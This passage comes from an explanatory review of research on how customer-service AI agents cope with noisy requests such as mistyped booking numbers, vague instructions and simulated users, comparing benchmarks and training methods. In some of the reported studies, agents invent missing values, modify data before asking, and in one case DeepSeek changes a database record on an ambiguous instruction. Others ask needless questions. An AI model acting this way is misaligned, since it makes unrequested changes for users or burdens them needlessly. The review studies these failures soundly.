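Deleting the failure led to the most repetition, because the model then saw the same text as before and made the same mistake. Blocking repeats led to the least repetition but solved no more tasks. In one run, the blocked model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. With only 24 tasks, the success rates are very uncertain.

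A misspelled name could make these remedies less effective. Even if the software removes the failed lookup, the customer's message still contains "Jonh Smiht", and the model can copy it from there. Blocking that string would force the model to write another name, which might be John Smith or an invented one. A tool that returns the closest names in its records would give the agent something better to try. In Gumaan's tests, however, a longer error message with a corrective hint barely changed how likely the models were to repeat themselves.

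These models are far smaller than the ones most companies would use for customer service. Within each model family tested, the larger models were less prone to repetition. A line fitted to all six results suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters. However, the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

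## Conversations with simulated users who give noisy instructions

Suppose John Smith mistypes his booking number, 48213, as 48231, and the lookup fails. In a test of single requests, the agent has nobody to ask. In a conversation, it can tell him that no such booking exists, and he can check his email and type the correct number. The extra turns give an agent more chances to recover from a noisy request, but an early mistake can also persist through them.

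### Correcting an error or carrying it forward

Suppose an agent starts with a wrong value in 10% of conversations and runs two checks before changing the booking, a lookup and a confirmation. If each check catches half of the errors that reach it, the wrong value remains in 2.5% of conversations (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). This assumes that the checks fail independently, but both may miss the error if the wrong value is another passenger's booking number.

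The wrong number also stays in the conversation after the user corrects it. By the time John types 48213, the text may already contain 48231 in his first message, the agent's lookup, the error and the agent's reply. A weak agent could go back to the old number, as Gumaan's small models did with failed calls, or fail to apply the correction, as Ray and Barres's voice agents often did.

An error found after the booking has changed is harder to fix, because the agent needs a second tool call to reverse the first and the original seat may be gone.

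### A goal, some facts and a manner

To test conversations in bulk, researchers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer. Its prompt sets out what the customer wants, what he knows and how he writes. For John Smith it might read:

```
Goal: move your flight to 3 December 2026.
Facts: your name is John Smith. Your booking number is 48213.
Manner: you are in a hurry. In your first message, mistype the
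        number as 48231. Give the right one only if the agent
        tells you that it cannot find your booking.
```

A simulated user's manner can come from a list of noise types or from personality traits. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives each simulated user a score from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreeableness, and developers can add other traits, such as patience. For a large test, the software draws the scores from a bell curve around a chosen average, so a team can create hundreds of mostly impatient customers.

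The agent talks with the simulated user and makes tool calls to a simulated booking system. Success usually depends on the final state of the database. In some tests, a model also grades the conversation against a list of requirements.

### Five kinds of user noise

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *AgentNoiseBench*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They added noise to two existing benchmarks: τ²-bench, the customer-service test that Tajdini and colleagues also used, and VitaBench, which covers tasks such as food delivery. They took the noise types from logs of people using agents, choosing types that were common and harmful, but they don't report how common each one was.

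Their examples all start from a customer who wants to know exactly how many suitcases his reservation allows:

| Type | Definition | Change to the suitcase question |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The instruction is underspecified | He no longer mentions the reservation |
| Inconsistent | Instructions conflict with each other | He thinks it may be one suitcase or three |
| Redundant | The instruction includes irrelevant context | He asks the same thing twice |
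| Topic drift | The instruction moves away from the main task | He also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| Boundary probing | The user tests the limits of the agent's knowledge | He asks about taking an extra case or avoiding the fee |

The ambiguous version is close to a case of missing information, although an agent can still answer it by asking for the booking number. In the inconsistent version, the user sounds more unsure than contradictory.

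None of the five types includes misspelling. Wang, Chen and colleagues mention typos only as something future work could add, so the drops they report do not measure the effect of typos, including mistyped booking numbers.

### Noise chosen to do harm

A language model writes the noisy messages. Wang, Chen and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and repeatedly revise its instructions, keeping the version that does the most damage to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3. In simplified notation, they look for

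θ* = argmax *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), provided that *G*(*x*; θ) is still solvable

Here *x* is the original message, θ the instructions to the noise generator *G*, and *L* the loss in performance of the reference agent *A*. The test then uses the best instructions, unchanged, for every agent.

This tests all the agents under comparable conditions, but it selects noise by how much it lowers performance rather than how often customers write that way. The results should therefore be worse than they would be with typical customers. Oddly, o3 was among the models least affected by user noise on τ²-bench, where its success rate fell from 70% to 68%. If o3 was the reference agent, the search for damaging instructions had little effect on the model it targeted.

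Wang, Chen and colleagues state the condition that tasks stay solvable but don't explain how they checked it.

### User noise and tool noise

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 24 models, some of them with reasoning both on and off, and ran each task four times. Separately from the user noise, they also corrupted what the tools returned, with errors, missing fields and false information. Averaging their 25 sets of results gives these success rates:

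| Benchmark | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

User noise lowered success rates by 7.2 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 points on VitaBench. Individual models lost 2 to 12 points on τ²-bench and 0 to 13 points on VitaBench. GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 72% on τ²-bench and from 53% to 45% on VitaBench.

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 20.8%, is much larger because it is a relative drop and combines user noise with tool noise, including results from search tasks that had no user. In relative terms, user noise alone reduced average success by about 11% on τ²-bench and 19% on VitaBench. The plain-language summary of *AgentNoiseBench* on the conference's website calls agents "surprisingly sensitive" to noise without separating the two kinds.

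Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that agents cope better with user noise than with tool noise, because a model can often work out what a customer meant but not what a broken tool should have returned. The τ²-bench results fit this explanation well, but on VitaBench the gap is under 2 points, and 11 of the 25 results are at least as bad under user noise as under tool noise.

They also measured how uncertain models were at each step in 50 conversations. User noise made the models most uncertain at the start, while tool noise kept uncertainty high from the middle onwards. This is consistent with agents working out what a customer means as they go. Yet in most models, noise did the most damage when it came in the middle. The researchers suggest that an agent is cautious early on and has few choices left near the end, but in between it tends to accept new information as reliable. A wrong booking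 number that John gives halfway through might then be more dangerous than one in his first message, though nobody has tested that.

Reasoning before answering did not consistently make models more or less robust to user noise. Of the eight models tested on τ²-bench both with and without reasoning, four lost a smaller share of their success rate to noise with reasoning on, and four lost a larger share.

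### Which kind of user noise does most damage

Wang, Chen and colleagues describe contradictions as the most harmful user noise and say that ambiguity causes only limited damage. Their detailed results don't support the second claim. These are the average drops, in percentage points, across the 17 sets of results for each setting:

| Type | Shop customer service | In-store services | Food delivery |
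|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 18.2 | 15.8 | 2.9 |
| Inconsistent | 14.2 | 17.7 | −1.5 |
| Topic drift | 10.0 | 6.2 | −4.6 |
| Redundant | 8.3 | 10.3 | −3.8 |
| Boundary probing | 6.1 | 4.4 | −6.1 |

Ambiguity was the most harmful in two of the three settings and a close second in the other. This is consistent with agents often guessing at missing information instead of asking for it.

The negative numbers for food delivery mean that agents did better with noisy customers. This may be because the clean scores used for comparison were low, which is a simpler explanation than irrelevant questions occasionally prompting customers to reveal something useful. The paper gives clean scores for food delivery twice, once beside the user noise results and once beside the tool noise results. For the 15 models in both places, the second set averages about 10 points higher. Compared with that second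 set, all five kinds of user noise lowered success.

The airline results have a more serious problem. The scores with ambiguous users and with misleading tool output are identical for 15 of 16 models and differ by 0.1 for the sixteenth. The scores for boundary probing equal the clean scores for all 16 models. Unrelated experiments are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so somebody may have copied numbers between tables. A smaller oddity in the shop results is that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning have the same six scores except for one difference of 0.1.

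The small samples also make the results less certain. The researchers used a quarter of the tasks in each setting, or about 12 for the airline. If an agent solves one airline task in all four clean runs and fails it in all four noisy ones, its score drops by 8 points. User noise probably does lower success overall, because the finding holds for nearly every model on both benchmarks. The ranking of the five types is much less certain, and the airline breakdown is best ignored until the researchers explain it.

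### Training agents on noisy conversations

If agents fail because they were trained only on clean conversations, training them on noisy ones should help. An overlapping team, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), tested this idea in *Learning to Act under Noise* with a training method called NoisyAgent. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely.

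In NoisyAgent, up to half of the attempts at each task include noise. Some of it comes from simulated users who are ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant, and some from failing or misleading tools. Training compares clean attempts only with other clean attempts, and noisy with noisy. The score for each attempt is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

so an attempt doesn't look bad merely because its customer was difficult. Training starts without noise. Whenever the model's success on noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of its success on clean ones, the software makes the noise harsher and more frequent.

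Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way and compared them with models that had GSPO, the same type of reinforcement learning, without noise. Averaging their six settings gives:

| Model | Added training | Clean | Noisy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.1 points |
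| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 7.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 5.6 points |

Ordinary training improved both models but widened the performance gap between clean and noisy conversations. Adding noise to the training cut that gap by more than a third and slightly improved the clean results. Too little training on noisy conversations therefore probably causes some of the failures, though well over half of the gap remained.

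Too much noise in training hurt performance. The smaller model solved 21.5% of noisy food delivery tasks after mixed training, 16.0% after clean training, and 13.25% when every training attempt contained noise.

The experiment can't separate the effect of noisy users from that of faulty tools, because both training and testing combined the two. The improvement might come entirely from better handling of failed calls. The training noise was also similar to the test noise, so the results don't show whether the models would cope with a new kind, such as misspelled names. The main text describes artificial training tasks, but an appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, which also supplied the tests. If the appendix is right, the models may have trained on some of the test tasks. That would affect all the trained models alike, so the comparison between them could still be fair.

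### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Chen and colleagues also looked at 23 shop tasks that the noise-trained model solved under noise and the original model did not. In 18 of them (78%), the original model collected the information it needed but never made the crucial tool call. In one, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The original model verified his identity, found both orders and got his agreement, but then began recommending desk lamps and student discounts. The trained model made both tool calls for the returns right after he agreed.

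The researchers infer that noise mainly disrupts the step from understanding to acting. If they are right, neither better spelling correction nor more clarifying questions would have prevented these failures, because the agent already had the right values.

The keyboard conversation is limited evidence here because the noise came from the tools, which returned errors and corrupted fields, and not from the customer. The comparison is also with a model that had no added training, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have taught it to finish the job too. A comparison with the model trained without noise would be more informative.

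On the shop tasks, noise also nearly doubled the original small model's tool calls, from an average of 7.1 per conversation to 13.9. After training with noise, the model averaged 11.4 calls per noisy conversation, and its replies became about twice as long. Longer replies might contain more confirmations of names and order numbers, but Chen and colleagues didn't count those.

### Rewording, corrections and impatient customers

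Other studies vary the customer's wording or temper without the five noise types. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instruction and scored robustness as

robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

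A model that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9. Sensitivity to rewording varied substantially between models, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better. Most models coped well with tool failures, which is the opposite of the AgentNoiseBench result. The kind of failure probably explains the difference. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and an agent can often get past such a failure by trying again, which it can't do when a tool returns false information.

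The cap at 1 makes models look slightly more fragile than they are. Suppose rewording has no real effect, but chance makes the ratio 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half. The average score would then be 0.975 instead of 1. Agents did often get different results on identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across such runs with (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

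In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) put customers' corrections into the task text itself, so a request might read "booking 48231, no, 48213". Other changes included synonyms, new date formats and irrelevant details. Under the heavier mixture of changes, the success rate, judged by the final state of the system, fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 95.0% to 88.75% for GPT-4o. These figures come from only 20 tasks, which Gupta ran repeatedly, with faulty tools in half the runs. There was no simulated user, so the agent saw each correction before it acted. The test therefore measures whether the agent picks the later value, but doesn't show whether it can undo a mistake.

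A customer's manner can also affect the result. *ECom-Bench* (2025) had one model play shoppers with different temperaments and GPT-4o serve them:

| Simulated shopper | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Calm, patient and clear | 58.3% |
| Angry, patient and clear | 55.0% |
| Calm, impatient and clear | 48.1% |
| Calm, patient and vague | 45.0% |
| Angry, impatient and vague | 40.0% |

Vagueness did more harm than anger, which makes sense because an angry customer can still give the right order number. But the researchers picked 20 tasks on which temperament mattered a lot, so the results can't show how much it matters in ordinary conversations. With so few tasks, the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

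### When the simulated user knows too much

A simulated user may not send the agent the noise that the researchers intended, although in most of these tests they assume that it does. John's prompt has to include the correct number, 48213, because otherwise the conversation could never succeed. The model playing him can therefore see that number throughout, whereas a real customer who has mistyped his number believes that 48231 is right. The model might type 48213 in its first message despite its instructions, or correct the mistake before the agent has noticed anything.

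Such leaks make noise look less harmful than it is. If the noise reaches the agent in a share *s* of conversations and has no effect in the others, then

measured drop = *s* × drop when the noise reaches the agent

Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that their limited control over the simulated user may partly explain why user noise did less damage than tool noise in AgentNoiseBench. If half of the simulated users had failed to deliver their noise, the 7.2-point drop on τ²-bench would correspond to a 14.4-point drop for the rest. Paraphrased instructions raise the same doubt in τ-bench, where the task instruction normally goes to the simulated user, which then writes to the agent in its own words, so some of the rewording may never reach the agent.

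Automatic checks may miss simulated users who are too helpful. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether scoring methods could tell sound simulated users from deliberately faulty ones. The combined score reached 0.70 for users with a faulty goal but only 0.56 for users who favoured the agent, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Simulated users may also react less strongly than people do. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with studies of human participants, and found that simulations captured personality types fairly well but might miss how strongly people respond to an AI's behaviour. For example, a simulated user may patiently answer a fourth question when a real person would have given up.

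Altered instructions can also make noise look more harmful than it is, because they can leave a task solvable but change its correct answer. A customer who asks how to avoid a baggage fee has added a request that the stored answer may not cover. Chen and colleagues' inconsistent users include people whose needs change during the conversation. If a shopper decides to return the mouse but keep the keyboard, an agent that does as he asks can fail a test that still requires two returns.

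Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A model that rewrites such tasks to make them harder will probably introduce more errors unless people check the results. For each noisy conversation, a checker would need to confirm that the intended noise appears in the user's messages and that the stored answer still matches what the customer wants.

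## Experiments on whether agents ask or guess

An agent that is unsure of a value can act on its best guess or ask the user first. The choice depends on the probability *p* that the guess is wrong, the cost *L* of a wrong call, and the cost *c* of a question, which includes the user's time and the chance that he gives up. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

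### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a guess has a 5% chance of being wrong and a question costs $1. If changing the wrong ticket costs $200, guessing costs $10 on average (0.05 × $200), so the agent should ask. It should ask about the ticket whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. If a weather lookup for the wrong city costs $0.10, the agent should never ask about the city, because even a certain error costs less than the question.

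Asking doesn't always correct a wrong guess. If it corrects only a share *q* of them, asking is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*. In Ray and Barres's voice calls, only 26% of wrong values ended up right after the agent read them back. At that rate, the ticket question would save $2.60 on average, which is still more than it costs.

The agent's third option is a read-only lookup, which lowers *p* before it asks anyone. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for ticket changes and 50 give a wrong booking number. A lookup costs one cent, and comparing the name on the booking with the customer's name exposes 48 of the 50 errors.

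| Policy | Questions | Wrong changes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every number as typed | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Ask every customer | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Look up every booking and ask only if the names differ | 48 | 2 | $458 |

Once the names match, the chance of error is about 0.2% (2 in 952). Guessing then costs about 42 cents on average, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Some customers will misspell their names and be asked needlessly, but 20 such questions would add only $20.

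Value-of-information reasoning weighs how much an answer would help against the burden of asking the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to agents that assist people. One of the paper's prompts limits the number of questions and instructs the model not to repeat the user's query back in different words.

The agent has to estimate *p*, the chance of error, which is much easier for a missing date than for a wrong but plausible booking number. It may put *p* near zero for the booking number and never consider asking. An agent that asks about missing values when it should could therefore still fail to notice corrupted ones.

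### Asking about missing and wrong values

NoisyToolBench is the only tool-call test here that separately scores questions about wrong values. Wang and colleagues, who also collected the volunteers' 1,000 requests, built it by altering 200 clean requests by hand. Each item has the faulty request, the available tools, the question the agent should ask, the user's answer and the correct calls. A second person checked each item, and the team redid any disputed ones. The scores move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests that the test has 50 requests for each of the four faults rather than following the proportions in the volunteers' requests.

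The test has three measures of accuracy:

- whether the agent asks the expected question at any point
- whether it makes all the expected calls with the right arguments
- whether its final answer does what the user wanted, based on what the tools returned

It also counts redundant questions and the total number of steps, including reasoning, questions and calls.

The paper's introduction describes GPT-4o as standing in for the user, but the detailed method uses a simpler program that measures how similar the agent's question is to the expected one. If they are similar enough, the program sends the stored answer. Otherwise, it replies that it can't provide more information. This makes the test easy to repeat, but an agent could ask a sensible question in unexpected words and get no answer. GPT-4o only judges the calls and the final answers. When people checked 50 cases, the automatic evaluation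 was 90% accurate.

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with their own method, Ask-when-Needed, which prompts the model to check the request against the tool's documentation before every tool call. The model should ask if details are missing or appear wrong, and say so if no tool can do the job. It calls the tool only when it needs no further information.

The table averages the published results for eight models that reasoned step by step, first with ordinary prompting and then with Ask-when-Needed. When a request is beyond the tools, the agent is expected to admit this, so there are no calls to score.

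| Fault | Expected question | Correct calls | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 38% → 78% | 32% → 52% | 21% → 38% |
| Several possible referents | 21% → 69% | 27% → 44% | 18% → 30% |
| Errors in the information | 18% → 53% | 16% → 37% | 13% → 28% |
| Beyond the tools | 24% → 77% | – | – |

Requests with errors scored lowest on every measure with either prompt. GPT-4o asked the expected question for 52% of the requests with missing information but only 12% of those with errors. Ask-when-Needed raised these figures to 90% and 60%. The models tested range from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are out of date. The gap between the two kinds of request may well persist in newer models, though, because a schema shows which values are required but not which are correct.

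The models may have improved on errors without getting better at detecting them. Ask-when-Needed warns the model that the user may be wrong, and every request in this category contains an error, so a model could do well by routinely asking users to confirm their details. Most of those questions would be needless with real customers. Under the new prompt, the eight models asked about one redundant question for every three requests with missing information or errors. With another baseline method, which searches through alternative plans, Gemini 1.5 asked an average of 5.3 redundant questions per request with missing information.

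The agents also sometimes failed after asking the right question. On requests with missing information, they asked it 78% of the time but made the correct calls only 52% of the time. Some of these failures were unrelated to noise, since GPT-4o gave a correct final answer to only 54% of a separate set of clean requests. With Ask-when-Needed, it answered 51% of them correctly, so the prompt did little harm there. However, Wang and colleagues don't say how many questions the agents asked about clean requests, and a developer would need to know that before using the prompt with every customer.

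### Why models invent missing values

Wang and colleagues blame invented arguments on next-token prediction, the training objective in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. This is partly plausible, since a model trained on many weather requests can easily produce a likely city, and nothing in the objective requires it to check whether the user named one. But they don't test this claim, and some of their results suggest that the objective can't be the whole cause. GPT-4o asked far more often after its prompt was changed, without further training.

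*When2Call* provides better evidence. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara took requests that people had written for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. For each of 1,062 test questions, they chose a required argument and had a model rewrite the request without it. They used only tools with at least two required arguments, so that each request still had some content. For other questions, the correct response was a tool call or an admission that the available tools couldn't help.

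A model that always called a tool would score about 35%. The openly available models scored between 43% and 51%. GPT-4o scored 61%, but on a smaller set of 300 questions and with a different scoring method. The Qwen and xLAM models chose a follow-up question in more than half of the cases that needed one, but they often invented the missing argument instead. The researchers suspect the training data is the cause, because public collections of tool-calling examples contain few follow-up questions or admissions of failure.

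They then trained two small models with and without examples of when not to call a tool:

| Model | Training | When2Call accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Ordinary tool-calling examples | 47.8% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | When2Call examples added | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | Preferences between right and wrong responses | 69.1% | 54.0% |
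| 8 billion parameters | Ordinary tool-calling examples | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | When2Call examples added | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | Preferences between right and wrong responses | 70.0% | 62.5% |

The training with added examples still used next-token prediction, so a model can learn to ask as well as to guess with that objective. The choice of examples seems to matter more than the objective.

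But this training also made the models call tools too rarely. The smaller model lost 6.2 points on ordinary calls, and the larger one lost 4.7. Preference training, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, avoided this loss in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one. In some pairs the correct response was a tool call, which presumably kept the models from avoiding tools too often.

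Scoring rules may also encourage guessing. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a model raises its score by guessing. This could explain why o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length, almost never asked questions in NoisyToolBench with ordinary prompting. Neither NoisyToolBench nor When2Call separates the effect of scoring from the effect of the training examples.

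### Agents that act before they ask

NoisyToolBench stores an answer for each expected question. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulated users with different manners. It gave agents 200 transparent tasks, in which they worked with a database or an operating system and could inspect its contents, and 150 service tasks, in which they called outside APIs and saw only what those returned. The researchers kept only tasks that at least two of three reference models had solved from a clear request.

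A language model then added one of four faults to each request. An *intention* fault obscures the goal, for instance with an unrelated remark about the stock market. A *premise* fault assumes something false, such as a film festival that doesn't exist. A *parameter* fault leaves a needed value missing or vague, such as the date of a football match. An *expression* fault makes the wording ambiguous, as when "deciding methods" replaces a question about the method called "decision".

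Each agent faced the faulty requests twice, once with no means of asking and once with five kinds of message for the user. It could request a value, offer a choice, propose an alternative, confirm a risky step or report an obstacle. On the transparent tasks, the seven models averaged 84.2% with clear requests and did much worse with faulty ones:

| Fault | Asking not possible | Asking possible | Gain |
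|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 47.6% | 56.5% | 8.8 points |
| Premise | 49.9% | 59.3% | 9.5 points |
| Parameter | 41.2% | 60.3% | 19.1 points |
| Expression | 45.8% | 61.2% | 15.4 points |

These averages come from the detailed results in the appendix. One table in the main text gives much lower scores for GPT-5.2, though the gain it shows on parameter faults is similar.

Asking helped most when a value was missing, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. The large drop without asking is less informative because the researchers told the model that created the faults to make requests that an agent could solve only after clarification. If the model had always succeeded, agents that couldn't ask should have failed almost every time. They actually scored 41% to 50%, which suggests that many of the faults left the task recoverable, or that agents often guessed correctly.

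A question could also help less if the user avoided giving details. Success averaged 57% with these users, compared with 70% with hurried, impulsive users and 67% with logical, precise ones. In the earlier calculation, an evasive user lowers *q*, which reduces the value of asking.

Bao and colleagues measured how often agents acted too soon on tasks that involved high-risk tools. An agent passed if it asked a useful question before using such a tool, or never used one. The pass rate was nearly 60% for intention faults but about 29% for premise faults (a false assumption) and parameter faults (a missing value). The conference's plain-language summary of *DRIFT-BENCH* says more mildly that agents "sometimes take risky actions".

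The harm from acting early depends on which tools count as high-risk. Many of the paper's examples are simple database queries, which do no damage when run early. In one worse example, a user told DeepSeek to give a column a "sensible" value wherever two rows were "adequately related". The model noted that the request was ambiguous, then changed a record because two teams had played the same number of games. It had no way to ask in that run, but it could have refused to make the change.

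### When the option to ask broke the agent

On the service tasks, success fell when agents could ask. Bao and colleagues call this a "clarification paradox" and describe the drop as universal, but their detailed results show that three of the seven models caused nearly all of it:

| Models | Asking not possible | Asking possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.4% | 52.4% |
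| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 4 | 57.2% | 11.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fell from 51% to 3%. Bad questions are unlikely to explain a drop this large. In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrote valid tool calls until it was given the option to ask, then left out quotation marks and brackets. In another, an agent with the option to ask gave up after a search returned nothing, without asking the user anything, although it had moved on and finished the task when it didn't have that option.

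Both failures probably have more to do with how the test offered the option than with asking itself. A developer can avoid a separate reply format by making the question an ordinary tool call. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask during long tasks, does this with a tool called `ask_user`. For John Smith's ambiguous date, the call would be:

```json
{
  "name": "ask_user",
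  "arguments": {
    "question": "Do you want to fly on 3 December or 12 March?"
  }
}
```

The prompt in that study also includes a warning that the task may be missing critical information. This warning probably makes agents ask more often than they would in normal use, where most requests may be complete.

### Questions the user has already answered

The most recent evidence on how often agents ask comes from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. The users leave some requirements unsaid, most often on tasks that involve finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

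Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. On the same tasks, runs with a question went better than runs without one for four models and worse for five. This comparison can't show whether the questions caused the difference, because agents ask more on difficult tasks.

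The simulated users also gave unreliable answers. In 78% of cases the answer added details that weren't in the task, and in 9% it contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. This is probably partly a flaw in the simulation, but real customers can also answer carelessly. The agent may then trust the new value over a correct one it already had.

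Agents adjusted to what the user wanted. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% when the user told them to act. When the user wanted to review the action, they asked mostly to get confirmation.

These experiments support asking when gaps are visible, since questions helped in both NoisyToolBench and the transparent tasks of Drift-Bench. Needless questions take time and annoy people, and training or prompting agents to ask more can produce the wrong questions. Mandatory checks made Ray and Barres's voice agents more accurate but lengthened their calls.

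A test that includes both vague and clear requests can measure whether agents ask when they need to and avoid asking when they don't. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask and tests it on both kinds of instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how accurately they decided whether to ask.

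The mix of requests matters here too. Suppose an agent asks about 80% of requests with a gap and 10% of clear ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask:

| Requests with a gap | Useful questions | Needless questions | Share of questions that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 15% | 120 | 85 | 41% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |

A test in which half the requests are vague can make an agent seem to ask questions at the right times, even if most of its questions to real customers would be unnecessary. Developers need to know how often their own users leave out needed information before they can tell whether an agent asks too many questions.

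### Tests with a wrong value in the request

Most tests of asking remove a value and check whether the agent notices. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a test that also withholds arguments, but grades the agent's questions, giving low marks for vague questions and for guessed or placeholder values. *When and What to Ask* (2026) has one set of questions with missing details and another in which the user confidently makes false claims, but it tests answers to questions, not tool calls.

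| Test | Fault in the request | Does it include a wrong value? |
|---|---|---|
| *When2Call* | A required argument is missing | No |
| *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* | Arguments are missing | No |
| Bao and colleagues | Missing values, false assumptions, ambiguity and irrelevant matter | False assumptions, but no misspelled names or numbers in the examples |
| *When and What to Ask* | Missing details or false claims | False claims, with the original facts left intact |
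| Wang and colleagues | Missing, ambiguous or wrong information, or no suitable tool | Yes, in about 50 requests |

Only NoisyToolBench comes close to testing how an agent responds when a customer mistypes booking number 48213 as 48231. Typos are one possible source of the errors in its instructions, but the results don't separate misspelled names from wrong passwords or impossible dates. A model that notices an impossible date may still accept a plausible but wrong booking number, so the average score across these errors is weak evidence of how well it handles either.

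A false assumption is also easier to check than a typo, because a search for a festival that doesn't exist finds nothing, while a lookup for a mistyped number such as 48231 may find another passenger's booking.

### Holding back a doubtful call

Broecker and colleagues block tool calls that seem unreliable. Their filter has the model answer the same request two to five times and measures how much the calls differ. It can also use the model's word probabilities or internal state. A small classifier, trained on requests with known answers, then estimates whether the calls are reliable. If the estimated reliability is too low, the software discards the call and returns "I don't know".

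To score this, the researchers give a correct call one point, a wrong call minus one, and "I don't know" zero:

score = (correct calls − wrong calls) / total

Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 calls right, for a score of 0.40. If the filter blocks 20 of the wrong calls and 10 of the right ones, 60 right and 10 wrong calls remain. The score rises to 0.50, even though the agent would have handled ten of the blocked requests correctly.

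The researchers tested three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. These are results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Test set | No filter | Filter using only the text of the calls | Filter using all the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, Python | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| Choice of several tools | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Several calls and several tools | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| No suitable tool | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.229 |
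| APIGen, a set of generated requests | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.541 |

The filter usually helped, though using only the text made the score slightly worse on the simplest set. The text-only results matter to companies that use a model through an API and can't see its internal state. Filters trained on one model's calls also worked on the other models' calls, usually with a slightly smaller gain.

Errors count for much less in the score than in the ticket example. If a call has probability *p* of being wrong, making it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* points on average, so the agent should go ahead whenever *p* is below 50%. In the ticket example, where an error costs $200 and a question costs $1, it should go ahead only when *p* is below 0.5%. To reproduce that threshold, the score would have to deduct 199 points for a wrong call instead of one. Broecker and colleagues note that developers can change the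 penalty for their own use.

None of the requests contained deliberate typos, but the way the filter works suggests which kinds of noise it could catch. If John Smith gives no date, the model may invent a different one each time, which the filter could detect. The name "Jonh Smiht" might also produce some calls with the corrected spelling and some without. But a model will probably copy 48231 the same way every time, so the filter would probably miss an error in that number. Broecker and colleagues found a related failure when a model made the same mistake about a list of numbers in all five attempts, leaving no differences for the filter to detect.

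The filter can also block correct calls that differ only in form, such as `3x^2` and `3*x^2`. The same could happen with "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida". A developer could reduce the problem by converting values to a standard format before comparing them. The software could also ask the user about the argument that differs between the calls, which would be more useful than returning "I don't know".

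### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers

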